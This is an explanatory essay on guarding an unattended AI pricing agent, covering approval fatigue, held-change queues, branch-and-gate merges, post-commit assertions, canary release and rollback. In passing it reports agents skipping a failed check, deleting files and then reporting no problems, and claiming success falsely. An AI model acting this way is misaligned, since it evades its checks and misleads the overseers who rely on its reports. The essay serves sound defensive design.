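Other reasons are promises to act later. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of one hospital, found that the most common reason for overriding an alert was that the doctor would monitor the patient, given in 33% of overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked patients' records to see whether clinicians at 36 American practices kept that promise. The monitoring took place in only 43 (35.5%) of the 121 otherwise appropriate overrides where clinicians had promised it. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so others may do better. If the shop's agent writes "will confirm with supplier", the program should set a deadline and restore the old price if no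 confirmation arrives.

Two randomised trials tested how firmly an alert has to stop people. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied alerts about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common class of painkillers. It assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a standard passive alert or one that demanded a response. Clinicians responded as intended, by not reordering the drug, after 28% of the passive alerts and 25% of the alerts that demanded a response. These results are uncertain enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction, but they do not support the idea that having to respond makes people reconsider.

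The other trial, described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), used a much firmer alert that blocked orders combining warfarin with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Clinicians could get past it only by phoning the pharmacy or by entering the one accepted reason, that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They did not reorder the drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group, where pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk instead. Clinicians used the accepted reason only seven times.

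The block also delayed or prevented treatment for four patients, a large share of the 52 whose orders it stopped. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group. The alert's effect had begun to fade after three months.

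The trials used different drugs and control groups, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that blocking an action changes behaviour far more than requiring a response does, and that blocking will sometimes delay something urgent.

Doctors are short of time and often know things about the patient that the computer doesn't, whereas an agent doesn't get tired or annoyed and can write a full explanation for every change. This makes an agent's bad reasons harder to spot, because anyone can see that "Gjgfh" is worthless, but "supplier increase" looks plausible even when it's false. An agent can also try one wording after another until one passes. The hospital results are probably a better guide to how people who review an agent's changes will behave than to how the agent will.

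### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in the spring of 2026 and 97% in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. The experiment in which few testers refused a planted dangerous command is much better evidence of carelessness.

Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts disabled. About half of command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that approve some commands automatically. These rules are often much broader than they look. About 43% of users have rules that allow any program in a language such as Python to run, and a Python program can do almost anything.

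*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the system was approving actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. People report failures more readily than successes, so these counts can't show how often approval works.

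Whoever reviews the shop's held prices should therefore see the old and new prices, the pack size and the invoice cost, as well as the agent's explanation. The best reviewer is probably the person who buys from that supplier, because they can recognise a strange cost and phone the supplier to check it. The shop can also test whether the reviewer is paying attention by planting a false price in the queue every week or so, provided the program discards it whatever the reviewer decides.

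The agent must not be able to approve its own exceptions. If the price form has an "override" box that the agent can tick, some agent will eventually tick it. Anthropic describes an agent whose software release failed a check and who then tried again with an option that skipped the check.

### The queue of held changes

The larger version of the shop, which reprices 10,000 products a night, holds about ten correct prices and two wrong ones for review each night, or 84 a week. A reviewer who spends an hour on them every weekday, at six minutes each, gets through 50. The backlog grows by 34 a week and passes 400 within three months. Reviewing all 84 would take about an hour and forty minutes each weekday. If the program first releases the prices that match an invoice, and 90% of the correct ones do, about three a night remain. The reviewer can then check them all in about 25 minutes each weekday.

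Repeated proposals can make the queue look even longer. While a price change is on hold, the live price stays the same, so the agent will propose the change again the next night. The program should keep one entry per product and replace the old proposal with the new one.

An approval should cover only the exact old and new prices that the reviewer saw. If either has changed since, the program has to request approval again. Even a fairly capable checker can interpret an approval too broadly. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, its classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

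If nobody answers, the program should never treat silence as approval, because errors would get through whenever the reviewer was ill or on holiday. But keeping the old price isn't always safe. If the kettle's cost has risen to €60, the shop loses €35.10 on every one it sells at €24.90, and 300 sales would cost it €10,530. In that case the program should take the kettle off sale until someone answers. If the cost has risen from €15 to €16, the program can keep the old price for a few days while it sends a reminder and then tries a second reviewer.

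Claude Code hands control to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. If no user can answer, it ends the run. Stopping makes sense when later steps depend on the blocked one, but one price change rarely depends on another.

### Exceptions that expire by themselves

Engineers at Google sometimes have good reasons to get around the company's constraint service, such as needing to install an urgent security fix faster than the limits allow. An override can force the service to approve or refuse a request, switch off a constraint, or change its settings. Perot and Schulman explain that each override applies to a particular entity or type of action, has a maximum duration and expires automatically.

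Automatic expiry matters because nobody notices a missing limit. People complain when a limit is too tight because it produces false alarms, but a limit switched off for a weekend sale causes no trouble until an error gets through months later. The "don't ask again" button in a coding agent carries the same risk if the permission has no end date.

Changing a limit is usually safer than switching it off. Suppose the shop plans to sell its kettles at 40% off for a weekend. If it raises the limit on price cuts to 45%, for kettles only and until Sunday at midnight, the program accepts the sale price of €14.94 but still blocks a price of €2.49, which would go live if the limit were off.

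Ending the sale needs an exception too. Going back from €14.94 to €24.90 is a rise of 67%. The normal 20% limit would block it, and the shop would still be selling kettles at the sale price on Monday. When someone schedules the sale, the program should save each kettle's old price and create a second exception that allows a return to exactly that price.

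## Proposed-change branches and the gate before the live system

A program can hold back one kettle price by not writing it. Holding back a whole night's work is harder, because the shop's agent changes about 400 prices, some of which depend on others, and it may need to read its earlier changes before it can continue. A proposed-change branch lets the agent read and write as if it were using the live database. Customers see no difference until a program merges the branch, applying its changes to the live database.

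### Dry runs, test environments, sandboxes and backups

Engineers have several older tools that look similar to a branch but protect less.

A dry run lists what a program would do without doing it. Because it stores nothing, later steps can't use the results of earlier ones. If an agent reprices each pan and then adds up the price of the pan set, a dry run would calculate the set's price from the old pan prices. The real run may also differ from the dry run, especially if a language model makes the decisions both times. Merging a branch, by contrast, applies the same changes that the gate examined.

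A test environment is a separate system with its own data, which is often out of date. An agent that does well there still has to do the work again on the live system, where it may act differently.

A sandbox restricts which files or machines a program can reach, but anything the program writes inside those limits takes effect immediately. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxed agents deleting project files they had permission to change.

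A backup helps only after the damage is done. If the agent prices the kettle at €2.49 at two in the morning and someone restores the backup at eight, customers have had six hours to buy it at that price. If the backup is a code project's version history, an agent that deletes the project can delete the backup too, because Git, the standard tool, keeps the history in an ordinary folder inside the project.

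### One night's prices on a branch

At 2:00 a program creates the branch. Copying 10,000 prices would be quick, but copying a large company's database could take hours, so most systems use copy-on-write, where the branch starts as a reference to the existing data and stores only what changes. After the agent changes 400 prices, the branch stores those 400 rows and shares the other 9,600 with the live database.

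When the agent has finished, a program compares the branch with its starting point and produces the state diff:

```
product        before    after    change
kettle          24.90     2.49    -90.0%
frying pan      32.00    33.50     +4.7%
pan set         89.00    93.00     +4.5%
...
```

The diff contains only the net result. If the agent had first set the kettle's price to €2.49, then noticed the mistake and corrected it to €25.60, the diff would show only a 2.8% rise. The brief error does no harm on a branch, but on the live database customers could have bought the kettle for €2.49.

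Next, the gate applies its rules to the diff. For the shop, they could be:

```
check(branch):
    diff = all differences between the branch and its starting point

    reject the branch if
        its destination is not the retail database, or
        diff touches anything other than prices, or
        diff has more than 1,000 entries, or
        any new price is missing, not a number, or not above zero

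    held = entries with no matching supplier invoice, where the price
        moved more than 20% tonight, or
        is more than 25% from its level 30 days ago

    reject the branch if held has 10 or more entries
    add to held every entry linked to one already there
    approve the rest
```

These rules hold back the €2.49 kettle price and approve the other 399 prices. They reject the trade price list because of its destination. If a wrong setting had disguised the destination, the list's 10,000 entries would still have exceeded the batch limit. The nightly 1% surcharge passes for 22 nights. On the 23rd night, all 300 of that supplier's products exceed the 30-day limit, and the gate rejects the branch.

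The first half of the code checks all of the night's price changes together, which is impossible if each price goes live as soon as the agent writes it. The shop can also connect a spare copy of its website to the branch, which it couldn't do with a list of numbers, then load the kettle's page and place a test order. This would reveal a price that makes the checkout crash.

If the gate rejects the branch, a program deletes it and the live prices stay as they were. The agent's memory may need correcting too. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) warns about an agent that notes "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order, and still treats the order as placed after it fails. The shop's agent could similarly record that the kettle now costs €25.60 and base the next night's work on that. The paper lets the agent treat a change as made only after it gets a receipt for the committed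 change. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that leaves failed attempts out of its memory.

The agent must not be able to merge its own branch or edit the gate's rules. The rule that a diff may change only prices helps prevent such edits. Suppose the product table stores an allowed price range of €10 to €200 for kettles, and the gate keeps rejecting a price of €249. Without that rule, an agent trying to finish its task could widen the range, and both changes would pass.

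### When the live prices move first

Suppose the gate approves the night's changes at 2:40, including a rise in the kettle's price from €24.90 to €25.60. At 2:45 the owner sets the price to €34.90 because the supplier has reported a shortage. If the merge at 2:50 writes the branch's prices without checking the live ones, the price drops to €25.60 and nobody gets a warning. The branch had gone stale, meaning that the live state changed after the branch was created. Amazon's outage of October 2025 started in a similar way, when a program acted on a comparison that was no longer true.

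Running the gate's rules again at the moment of the merge would catch this case, because a fall from €34.90 to €25.60 is 27%. If the owner had chosen €27.90, though, the fall would be only 8% and would pass. The merge therefore also has to compare three values for each product: the price when the branch began, the price on the branch and the live price now. Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *CHRONOS*, describe a system that sorts every changed record in this way. Applied to the kettle, its five cases are:

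| When the branch began | On the branch | Live at the merge | What the merge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| €24.90 | €24.90 | €24.90 | Nothing |
| €24.90 | €25.60 | €24.90 | Writes €25.60 |
| €24.90 | €24.90 | €34.90 | Keeps €34.90 |
| €24.90 | €25.60 | €25.60 | Keeps €25.60 |
| €24.90 | €25.60 | €34.90 | Reports a conflict |

As with the change limit, the comparison and the write belong in a single transaction:

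```
merge(approved):
    in one transaction:
        lock the live prices of the products in approved
        drop entries whose live price has changed since the branch began
        apply the gate's rules again, using the live database
        write the remaining prices, or write nothing if the rules fail
```

Chronos is stricter and abandons the merge if anything in the live version has changed since the comparison, then repeats the comparison. For the shop, dropping the conflicting entries is enough, since the owner's price should take precedence and the agent can propose again the next night.

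Comparing prices still misses changes in whatever the agent used to calculate them. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an example on a cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on several services. One agent had to find and repair these services, while another had to create a small trial copy of one of them, using whatever version it was running. The second agent read the version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, before the first agent made its repairs at 8.2 seconds. Both reported success, but the trial copy had the faulty version and would have received real traffic at the next release. Giving each agent its own branch wouldn't have helped, because the agents changed different things and the merge would have found no conflict.

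The remedy is to record what the agent read and check that too. He and Yu divide these inputs into four types: data, outside evidence, policy and permission. In their example, an agent orders goods after looking at the stock level, a supplier's safety certificate, the spending rules and a manager's approval, any of which can change before it finishes. The certificate is the hardest to check because its issuer can revoke it without altering the file. A program that only confirms that the file is unchanged would accept a revoked certificate. Checking once isn't enough either, because the certificate could become invalid between the check and the commit. He and Yu's gate locks the inputs it controls and requires outside issuers to give guarantees that last until the change is permanent.

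They offer two levels of strictness. The strict level rejects a proposed change if any input has changed since the agent read it. The looser level allows inputs to change, but retests the proposal against the current ones. The looser level suits the shop better. If the agent uses the exchange rate, the strict level would reject nearly every branch, even though a 0.01% move in the rate makes no practical difference to the price of a kettle. He and Yu tested a prototype on 28 constructed sequences of events. It stopped every fault they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. Few outside services offer guarantees of this kind, so the method will be easiest to use where one company controls most of the inputs.

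Restarting an agent after every conflict can waste a lot of work, because an agent takes minutes while a database transaction takes milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues ran ten workloads in which agents competed for the same data, and tried the standard database method of discarding a transaction's work when its inputs have changed. Agents had to restart about once per trial. The runs took longer than running the agents one after another, and used 83% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). A gate should therefore first try the existing changes against the current state, which takes almost no time or compute, and rerun the agent only if that fails.

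### Treating the agent's output as a proposal

Ordinary transactions protect a change once a database has accepted it. They rely on the programmer having intended the change and had good grounds for it, which isn't safe to assume of a language model. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) adds a step before the transaction. The agent's output is only a proposal, and a program with fixed rules checks it against the current state to decide whether it may become a transaction.

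They illustrate this with a family's Thanksgiving plans. The father's flight is late, so an agent reschedules the afternoon. The new plan has the right format, but it uses the three o'clock driving time for a trip that now falls in rush hour, and it leaves out picking up Grandma. A database would accept this plan. Mnemosyne rejects it because the drive is impossible in the time allowed and because a new plan may not silently drop a commitment the system has already recorded.

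Mnemosyne also rejects a repair that removes the evidence of a fault unless a check shows that the fault is gone, because an agent can stop an alarm by deleting it, which is often easier than fixing the fault.

The system also rejects duplicates by giving each operation a key and accepting each key only once. If the connection fails just after a merge, the scheduler may treat the job as failed and run it again, and the agent could then add its surcharge to prices that already include it. If the shop used the date as the key, the gate would reject the second merge.

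Chang and Geng tested Temporal, a program companies use to run long, multi-step jobs reliably, with and without their gate. They gave it one valid repair and three faulty changes: a plan based on outdated information, a repair that destroyed evidence, and an undo operation that removed something other records still depended on. Temporal committed all four with ordinary checks on format, permitted steps and duplicates, but only the valid repair once the gate was added. In a separate trial, four language models proposed what to do after a disruption in the middle of a job. The gate accepted 24 of their 40 proposals, and no change that broke its rules reached the data. Checking reduced the number of operations the system could process per second by 5% to 7%.

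Four cases is a very small sample, and Chang and Geng chose faults for which they had already written rules. They point out that the guarantee covers only the hazards the rules describe, so a gate with no rule about rush hour would have accepted the impossible drive. The rejection rate is probably more useful to an operator. If two in five proposals are rejected, an unattended pipeline needs a plan for the work that doesn't get done.

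### Branches for code, tables and databases

Programmers have used branches for decades, and on GitHub they usually merge them through pull requests. GitHub's agentic workflows extend the idea to other actions, such as posting comments. The agent can only request writes, and GitHub holds the requests in a buffer and filters them before carrying any out. One filter removes requests for types of action that the workflow's author didn't permit. Another limits the number of requests, for instance to three pull requests per run. Others delete passwords and unwanted web addresses from the text.

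GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes one more check, in which a second AI model scans the buffered changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. No write goes ahead unless this model finishes and returns a "safe" verdict, so a crash also blocks the write. The model can access only the buffered changes and the original task, not the live repository. This protects the repository if someone manipulates the model, but it also means the model can't detect when a change has gone stale.

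Companies that maintain large data tables use a pattern called write-audit-publish. Tabular's *Write – Audit – Publish (WAP) Pattern* explains it for Apache Iceberg, a widely used table format. A pipeline writes new data to a staging branch, runs quality checks there, and then fast-forwards the main branch, which means pointing it at the version that passed. A fast-forward works only if the main branch hasn't moved since the staging branch began, so it also checks for staleness. AWS describes how the company Tubular Labs checks each branch against the complete dataset before publishing it. This can catch errors that don't show up in the new data alone, such as a product number that already belongs to something else.

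Some database systems can branch an entire database. Neon, which sells one, found that agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025). Agents often try several solutions at once and discard all but one, so most of the rollbacks may have been intentional, and the figures aren't an error rate. The ratios suggest that a database for agents needs branches that use very few resources, and that someone has to delete the abandoned ones.

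Branching one database is not enough if the agent changes several systems. When the shop adds a product, the price goes into a database, the photograph into a file store and the description into a search index. If a program merges these changes separately and the database merge fails, customers can find a product with no price.

Chronos branches several stores together by attaching number ranges to the data. Suppose the kettle's price of €24.90 has the range 1–99, and every reader sees the price whose range includes the reader's number. When the agent starts a branch, Chronos sets aside 1 as a record of the starting point, gives the branch 2–49 and moves the live shop to 50. The price is still €24.90 at all of these numbers. When the agent writes €25.60, Chronos stores it with the range 2–49 and leaves the old price with 1 and 50–99. To merge, Chronos stores €25.60 again with the range 51–99,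 which is hidden from the live shop while the shop's number is 50. Once every store has saved its part, Chronos moves the live shop to 52, and all the changes appear at once.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 32 agents that each investigated a different fault and filed a report in three stores. When each store merged separately, only ten agents finished without part of a report being missing at some point, and a monitoring program counted 154 such violations. Chronos had no violations and took 378 seconds. Running the agents one at a time also prevented violations but took 6,876 seconds. Everyday queries were 1.1 to 1.8 times slower than without branching. Chronos works only if every program reaches the data through it, since a direct write would bypass the number ranges. It also can't enforce a database's own rules, such as a ban on orders for products that don't exist, so the gate would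 have to check those.

### What 290 reports of damaged files suggest

The best evidence on what branches could prevent comes from coding agents. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly bug reports on GitHub. An agent had done confirmed harm in 158 of them, someone had demonstrated an attack in 49, and the other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

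Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. A branch can keep overwrites and deletions, together 83% of the reports, from reaching the live system. It can't undo a leak, because the attacker already has the secret. The branch would have to cover everything the agent can reach, however, since 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

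The harm was permanent in 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, including 23% in which everything affected was lost. In another 29%, recovery took considerable effort. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. Users noticed at once in 83% of cases, but they were usually sitting at the computer, whereas nobody would notice damage from an unattended run until morning.

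People are more likely to complain publicly about a lost thesis than about a file they restored in a minute, so 40% is probably too high for accidents in general. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked its output. The causes are more reliable than the percentages because individual cases show how each accident happened. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, which that symbol normally stands for. Command filters often failed because there are many ways to delete a file. Blocking `rm`, the usual command, doesn't stop an agent from deleting the file with a short Python program. A state diff shows the deletion whichever method the agent used.

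Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a file system that puts all of an agent's changes on a branch. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier point if something looks wrong. Only the user can merge the branch. Because reading a secret cannot be undone, YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files, and denies access if nobody answers in time.

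The YoloFS evaluation used 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of releasing the software. The other two replaced configuration files. The branch still protected the real files in all 11 tasks because the user had not yet merged anything.

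An unattended pipeline has no such user. If it merged whenever the agent judged its own work acceptable, the damage in those three tasks would reach the live system. Simple gate rules would have caught all three, such as rules that a run may not delete files that existed before it began, or change configuration files unless the task names them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. An agent would probably overlook more in a large project, where one installation can change thousands of files.

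YoloFS was also tested on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, to check that it didn't obstruct normal work. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Nearly all of that reduction came from work inside the project, where a branch makes it safe to proceed without asking. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task. It ran each command in a sandbox first and asked only if the command had to leave the sandbox. A sandbox can therefore keep interruptions low without a branch, but Codex's doesn't protect the files inside it.

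### E-mails, payments and other effects that can't wait on a branch

Lyu and colleagues object that much of what agents work on can't be branched, including production databases, clusters of running machines and other companies' services. An agent repairing a cluster has to make a change and see how the machines respond before it can decide what to do next, and it can't see that response in a private copy of the settings.

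The objection doesn't hold for databases, because Neon and Chronos can both branch them, although a company has to set this up before the agent starts. It does hold for clusters and most outside services. For these, Lyu and colleagues let agents write to the live system immediately, but require each tool to prepare a way to reverse its action before acting. Tools that send e-mails or make payments can't do this, so CoAgent doesn't let an agent use one until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished. This prevents an earlier agent from invalidating the later agent's reasons for acting.

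An outbox is a partial solution. The agent writes each e-mail to a table on the branch instead of sending it. If the gate approves the branch, the merge puts the new prices and the waiting e-mails into the live database in one transaction, and a separate program then sends the e-mails. If the gate rejects the branch, the prices and e-mails are both discarded. Suppose the shop e-mails everyone who has saved a kettle to their wish list when its price falls. The misread price of €2.49 could trigger 2,000 e-mails before the gate had checked it, but an outbox keeps them on the branch with the price, so the gate holds both.

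If the program crashes after sending an e-mail but before recording that it did, it will send the e-mail again when it restarts. Mnemosyne gives each outside action a key so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat, which works for payment services that support such keys but not for ordinary e-mail. A payment can also fail after the merge, leaving an unpaid order in the database. Mnemosyne is designed to feed such a failure back as new information, but Chang and Geng didn't test that part.

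An outbox doesn't help when the agent needs a reply before it can finish the job. If it orders 40 kettles and needs the delivery date to set the price, the order can't wait until the price is approved. The shop can sometimes split the job into two runs, one that places the order and another that sets the price after the supplier replies. Each run then has its own branch and gate, but if a check at the second gate fails, the kettles are already on their way.

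The gate should also apply limits to the outbox. A night with 40 price cuts might normally produce 3,000 e-mails, so 50,000 would be a good reason to reject the branch, even if every price is correct. So would a refund larger than the original order, or a message to an address that doesn't belong to a customer. These rules should be stricter than the ones for prices, because the shop can correct a price the next morning but can't take back an e-mail.

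## Post-commit assertions, gradual release and rollback

A change can pass the gate and still go wrong once it is live, because the gate tests a copy. In *How your open loop control planes are causing outages*, de Vesine describes how this happened at CrowdStrike, a security company whose update crashed customers' Windows machines in July 2024. CrowdStrike's validator and the software on those machines used different code to read the update. The validator accepted 21 fields, but the software expected 20 and crashed when it tried to use the 21st.

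A post-commit assertion tests the live system, so it can catch faults like this, though only after the change has taken effect. It also differs from general monitoring, which measures the same things every day regardless of what has changed. If last night's prices never reached the shop's website, monitoring shows nothing unusual, because a page with yesterday's price loads as fast as any other. The assertion catches the fault because it compares the displayed price with the new one.

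The agent's own report of success is weaker evidence than either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a code-checking tool and cut its output to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean", although the line shows only that the tool had run. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, 10.3% of the complaints described an agent that misstated its own actions. One user found that an agent had reported the work as done but left one of 15 files unchanged.

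A separate check can often find such errors in evidence that the agent already had. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents on controlling robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh model, shown only the final images those agents had received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

### Four things to assert

The simplest assertion is that the intended change is present. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines an action as successful only if the state afterwards contains all its expected effects, with the correct values. For the kettle, the condition could be:

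`page.product = "kettle" and page.price = 25.60 and page.currency = "EUR"`

A looser test, such as whether the kettle has a price, would also pass at €2,560. The paper points out that no program can infer the full condition from the agent's command alone, so someone has to write that condition for each type of task.

Another assertion checks that nothing else changed. A program saves the whole product table, including stock levels and descriptions, before the merge. It compares this copy with the table afterwards and fails if anything other than the 400 approved prices differs. People also edit the table at night, so the program needs the database's log of who changed what, or it will report the owner's new kettle price as a fault.

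Totals and other figures should also agree with a second source that the agent can't write to. The shop's warehouse system has its own list of products. If that list has 10,000 products and the website offers 9,700, the agent may have removed a supplier. The accounts contain the latest cost of each product, and few correct prices are below cost.

The last kind of assertion tests whether customers can still use the shop. A program can put a kettle in the basket, go through the checkout and cancel the order. At three in the morning, this is more useful than measuring the share of real checkouts that succeed, because there may be only a handful of real checkouts. The test should also cover systems that depend on the changed one. At Datadog, a monitoring company, one team had to switch between two copies of its system during an incident. This doubled the signals reaching another team's service,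 which ran short of memory. De Vesine says the first team's release checks now also test the second team's service.

These assertions catch different errors. The kettle at €2.49 passes the test for the intended change, because the agent meant to write that price, and customers have no trouble buying it. It fails only the comparison with its €15 cost. The trade price list can pass all four assertions, because a kettle at €21.17 is still above cost. The shop therefore needs the gate as well as the assertions.

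### A separate route and enough time

If a wrong setting sends the night's prices to a test database, an agent that checks its work through the same connection reads the new prices back and finds nothing wrong. An agent that checks before its transaction commits has a similar problem, because it can read its own uncommitted changes while customers still see the old prices.

The assertion therefore needs its own connection settings, a read-only account and a list of expected prices from the gate. The agent must not be able to edit or disable the assertion, and a missing result must count as a failure.

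De Vesine complains that many tools confirm only that they have accepted a command, and recommends that they keep checking the live system until the change has happened. If the shop's website stores copies of its pages for ten minutes, a test after one minute will find the old price and fail, even if the price was updated correctly.

Stopping at the first success is risky too. For *Incident-Arena* (2026), researchers built a test in which an outside program broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a test write that succeeded in the brief gap. Independent checks of the outcome rejected all 11 reports. An assertion should therefore wait for the change to appear and then confirm that it stays:

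```
assert_live(expected):
    for up to 15 minutes:
        read the product pages as a customer would
        stop waiting once every page matches expected
    fail if any page never matched
    read the pages again after 10 minutes and after 1 hour
    fail if any page no longer matches or does not load
```

### A small share first

An assertion limits damage much more if the shop releases only some of the changes before running it. Engineers call this first release a canary. For example, the shop could publish 20 of the night's 400 prices, run its assertions, and publish the rest only if the assertions pass.

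This works best against errors that affect many prices. If 10% of the new prices are wrong, a random 20 will include at least one wrong price about 88% of the time. If only the kettle's price is wrong, a random 20 will include it 5% of the time. Taking one price from each of the 40 suppliers is better than a random choice, because it tests every supplier's file. Even with two one-hour pauses, a run that starts at two o'clock finishes before morning.

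Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes AutoCanary, a system that tries a configuration change on a few of a service's machines and compares them with the others. The comparison helps distinguish a bad change, which affects only the machines that received it, from a general network fault, which affects both groups.

A change can affect many services, and AutoCanary blocks it if any service's check fails, so each extra check makes it more likely that a harmless change is blocked. In Meta's made-up example, a harmless change passes all three checks 86% of the time, but adding three more checks lowers this to 23%. Leaving out the least reliable check raises it to 76%. If the shop had 20 assertions that each passed on 99% of correct nights, all 20 would pass on only 82% of those nights.

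Meta finds unreliable checks by regularly running each one on a harmless change to a setting that no program reads. AutoCanary then skips the checks that fail too often. This cut the failure rate of individual checks by more than two thirds, and only one large incident since then might have been caught by a skipped check. The shop can test its assertions in the same way by replacing the kettle's price with an identical one. Any assertion that fails afterwards needs repair.

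### Microsoft's Gandalf

Microsoft has published results from Gandalf, a much larger system that decides whether updates to its Azure cloud may continue (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Each update passes through three trial environments, then a lightly used region, then busier ones. Gandalf collects error reports from the machines and stops an update that appears to be causing harm.

One part of Gandalf compares the hour before an update with the hour after it and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower part takes about three hours and covers 30 days to catch faults that appear late. Gandalf traced one set of crashes, which occurred between 24 and 72 hours after installation, to a network update.

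Finding which update caused a fault is difficult because Azure has more than 300 updates a day, and about 45% of its clusters receive several on the same day. For every fault on a machine, Gandalf counts a vote against each component updated there before the fault and a veto in favour of each one updated after it. A fault that was just as common before an update therefore counts little against that update. Gandalf also rules out an update unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault had received it.

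Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that runs customers' machines. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time, and no bad update caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf blocked 99.2% of the suspicious updates before they reached production. It also monitored more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage Azure, where it raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults.

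Li and colleagues give the recall for these management services as 99.8%, but Gandalf caught 37 faults and missed two, which is a recall of about 95% by the usual definition. The higher figure seems to be the share of all releases without a missed fault. For the other updates, the perfect score counts only serious outages, so it leaves out any smaller faults Gandalf missed. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, and they had no comparison group of updates without Gandalf. Even so, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early, which is strong evidence that gradual release with automatic tests prevents a lot of damage.

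The two misses came from poor data. In one, the logs were incomplete, and in the other, the faulty component reported general time-outs instead of specific errors. People were also a weak point. One team insisted that its update had not caused the failures, and the release manager asked to bypass the block. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that its update was at fault.

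The shop makes far too few changes to use Gandalf's statistical methods, but it can copy the order of release and the two time scales. That means running one set of assertions within the hour and another after a few days, when returns and complaints have come in.

### Tests that trigger repairs

A failed assertion can start a repair automatically. Google tried this with Prodtest, its tool for testing live services, when managers asked for five new computing clusters to be ready within a week. Engineers paired each test with a program to fix the fault. They intended every fix to be idempotent (running it twice has the same effect as running it once), so that teams could safely run their fixes every 15 minutes.

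Google later judged the approach "deeply flawed". The delay between a test, its fix and the next test made some tests pass and fail intermittently. Some fixes were also not idempotent, so a false failure could trigger a fix that left the system in an inconsistent state.

Suppose the kettle's price has correctly risen from €24.90 to €25.60, but the website shows an old copy of the page for an hour. If the repair program raises the price by 2.8% each time the test fails, four failures take the kettle to about €28.60. If the program instead sets the price to €25.60, the price stays correct however often it runs.

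Rollback is also a repair, so the same rule applies. Restoring a saved price of €24.90 twice is harmless, but undoing "the latest change" twice also removes an earlier change that was correct. After a single failed assertion, the shop should stop releasing prices, because stopping is nearly always safe. It should roll back only if the failure persists.

### What rollback can restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever performs the rollback must already have permission to write it back, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state. The change of the kettle's price to €2.49 can meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third once a customer has bought one.

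Rollback can also destroy correct work. If the shop discovers the error at 8 a.m. and restores the whole database from a 2 a.m. backup, it loses six hours of orders. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that an agent had edited and somebody else had then edited. Restoring the original file erased the later edit in all eight tests. A program that first checked for later edits kept them but left the agent's mistake in place. A merge removed the mistake and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs.

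For a price, the equivalent is a conditional command:

`UPDATE prices SET price = 24.90 WHERE product = 'kettle' AND price = 2.49`

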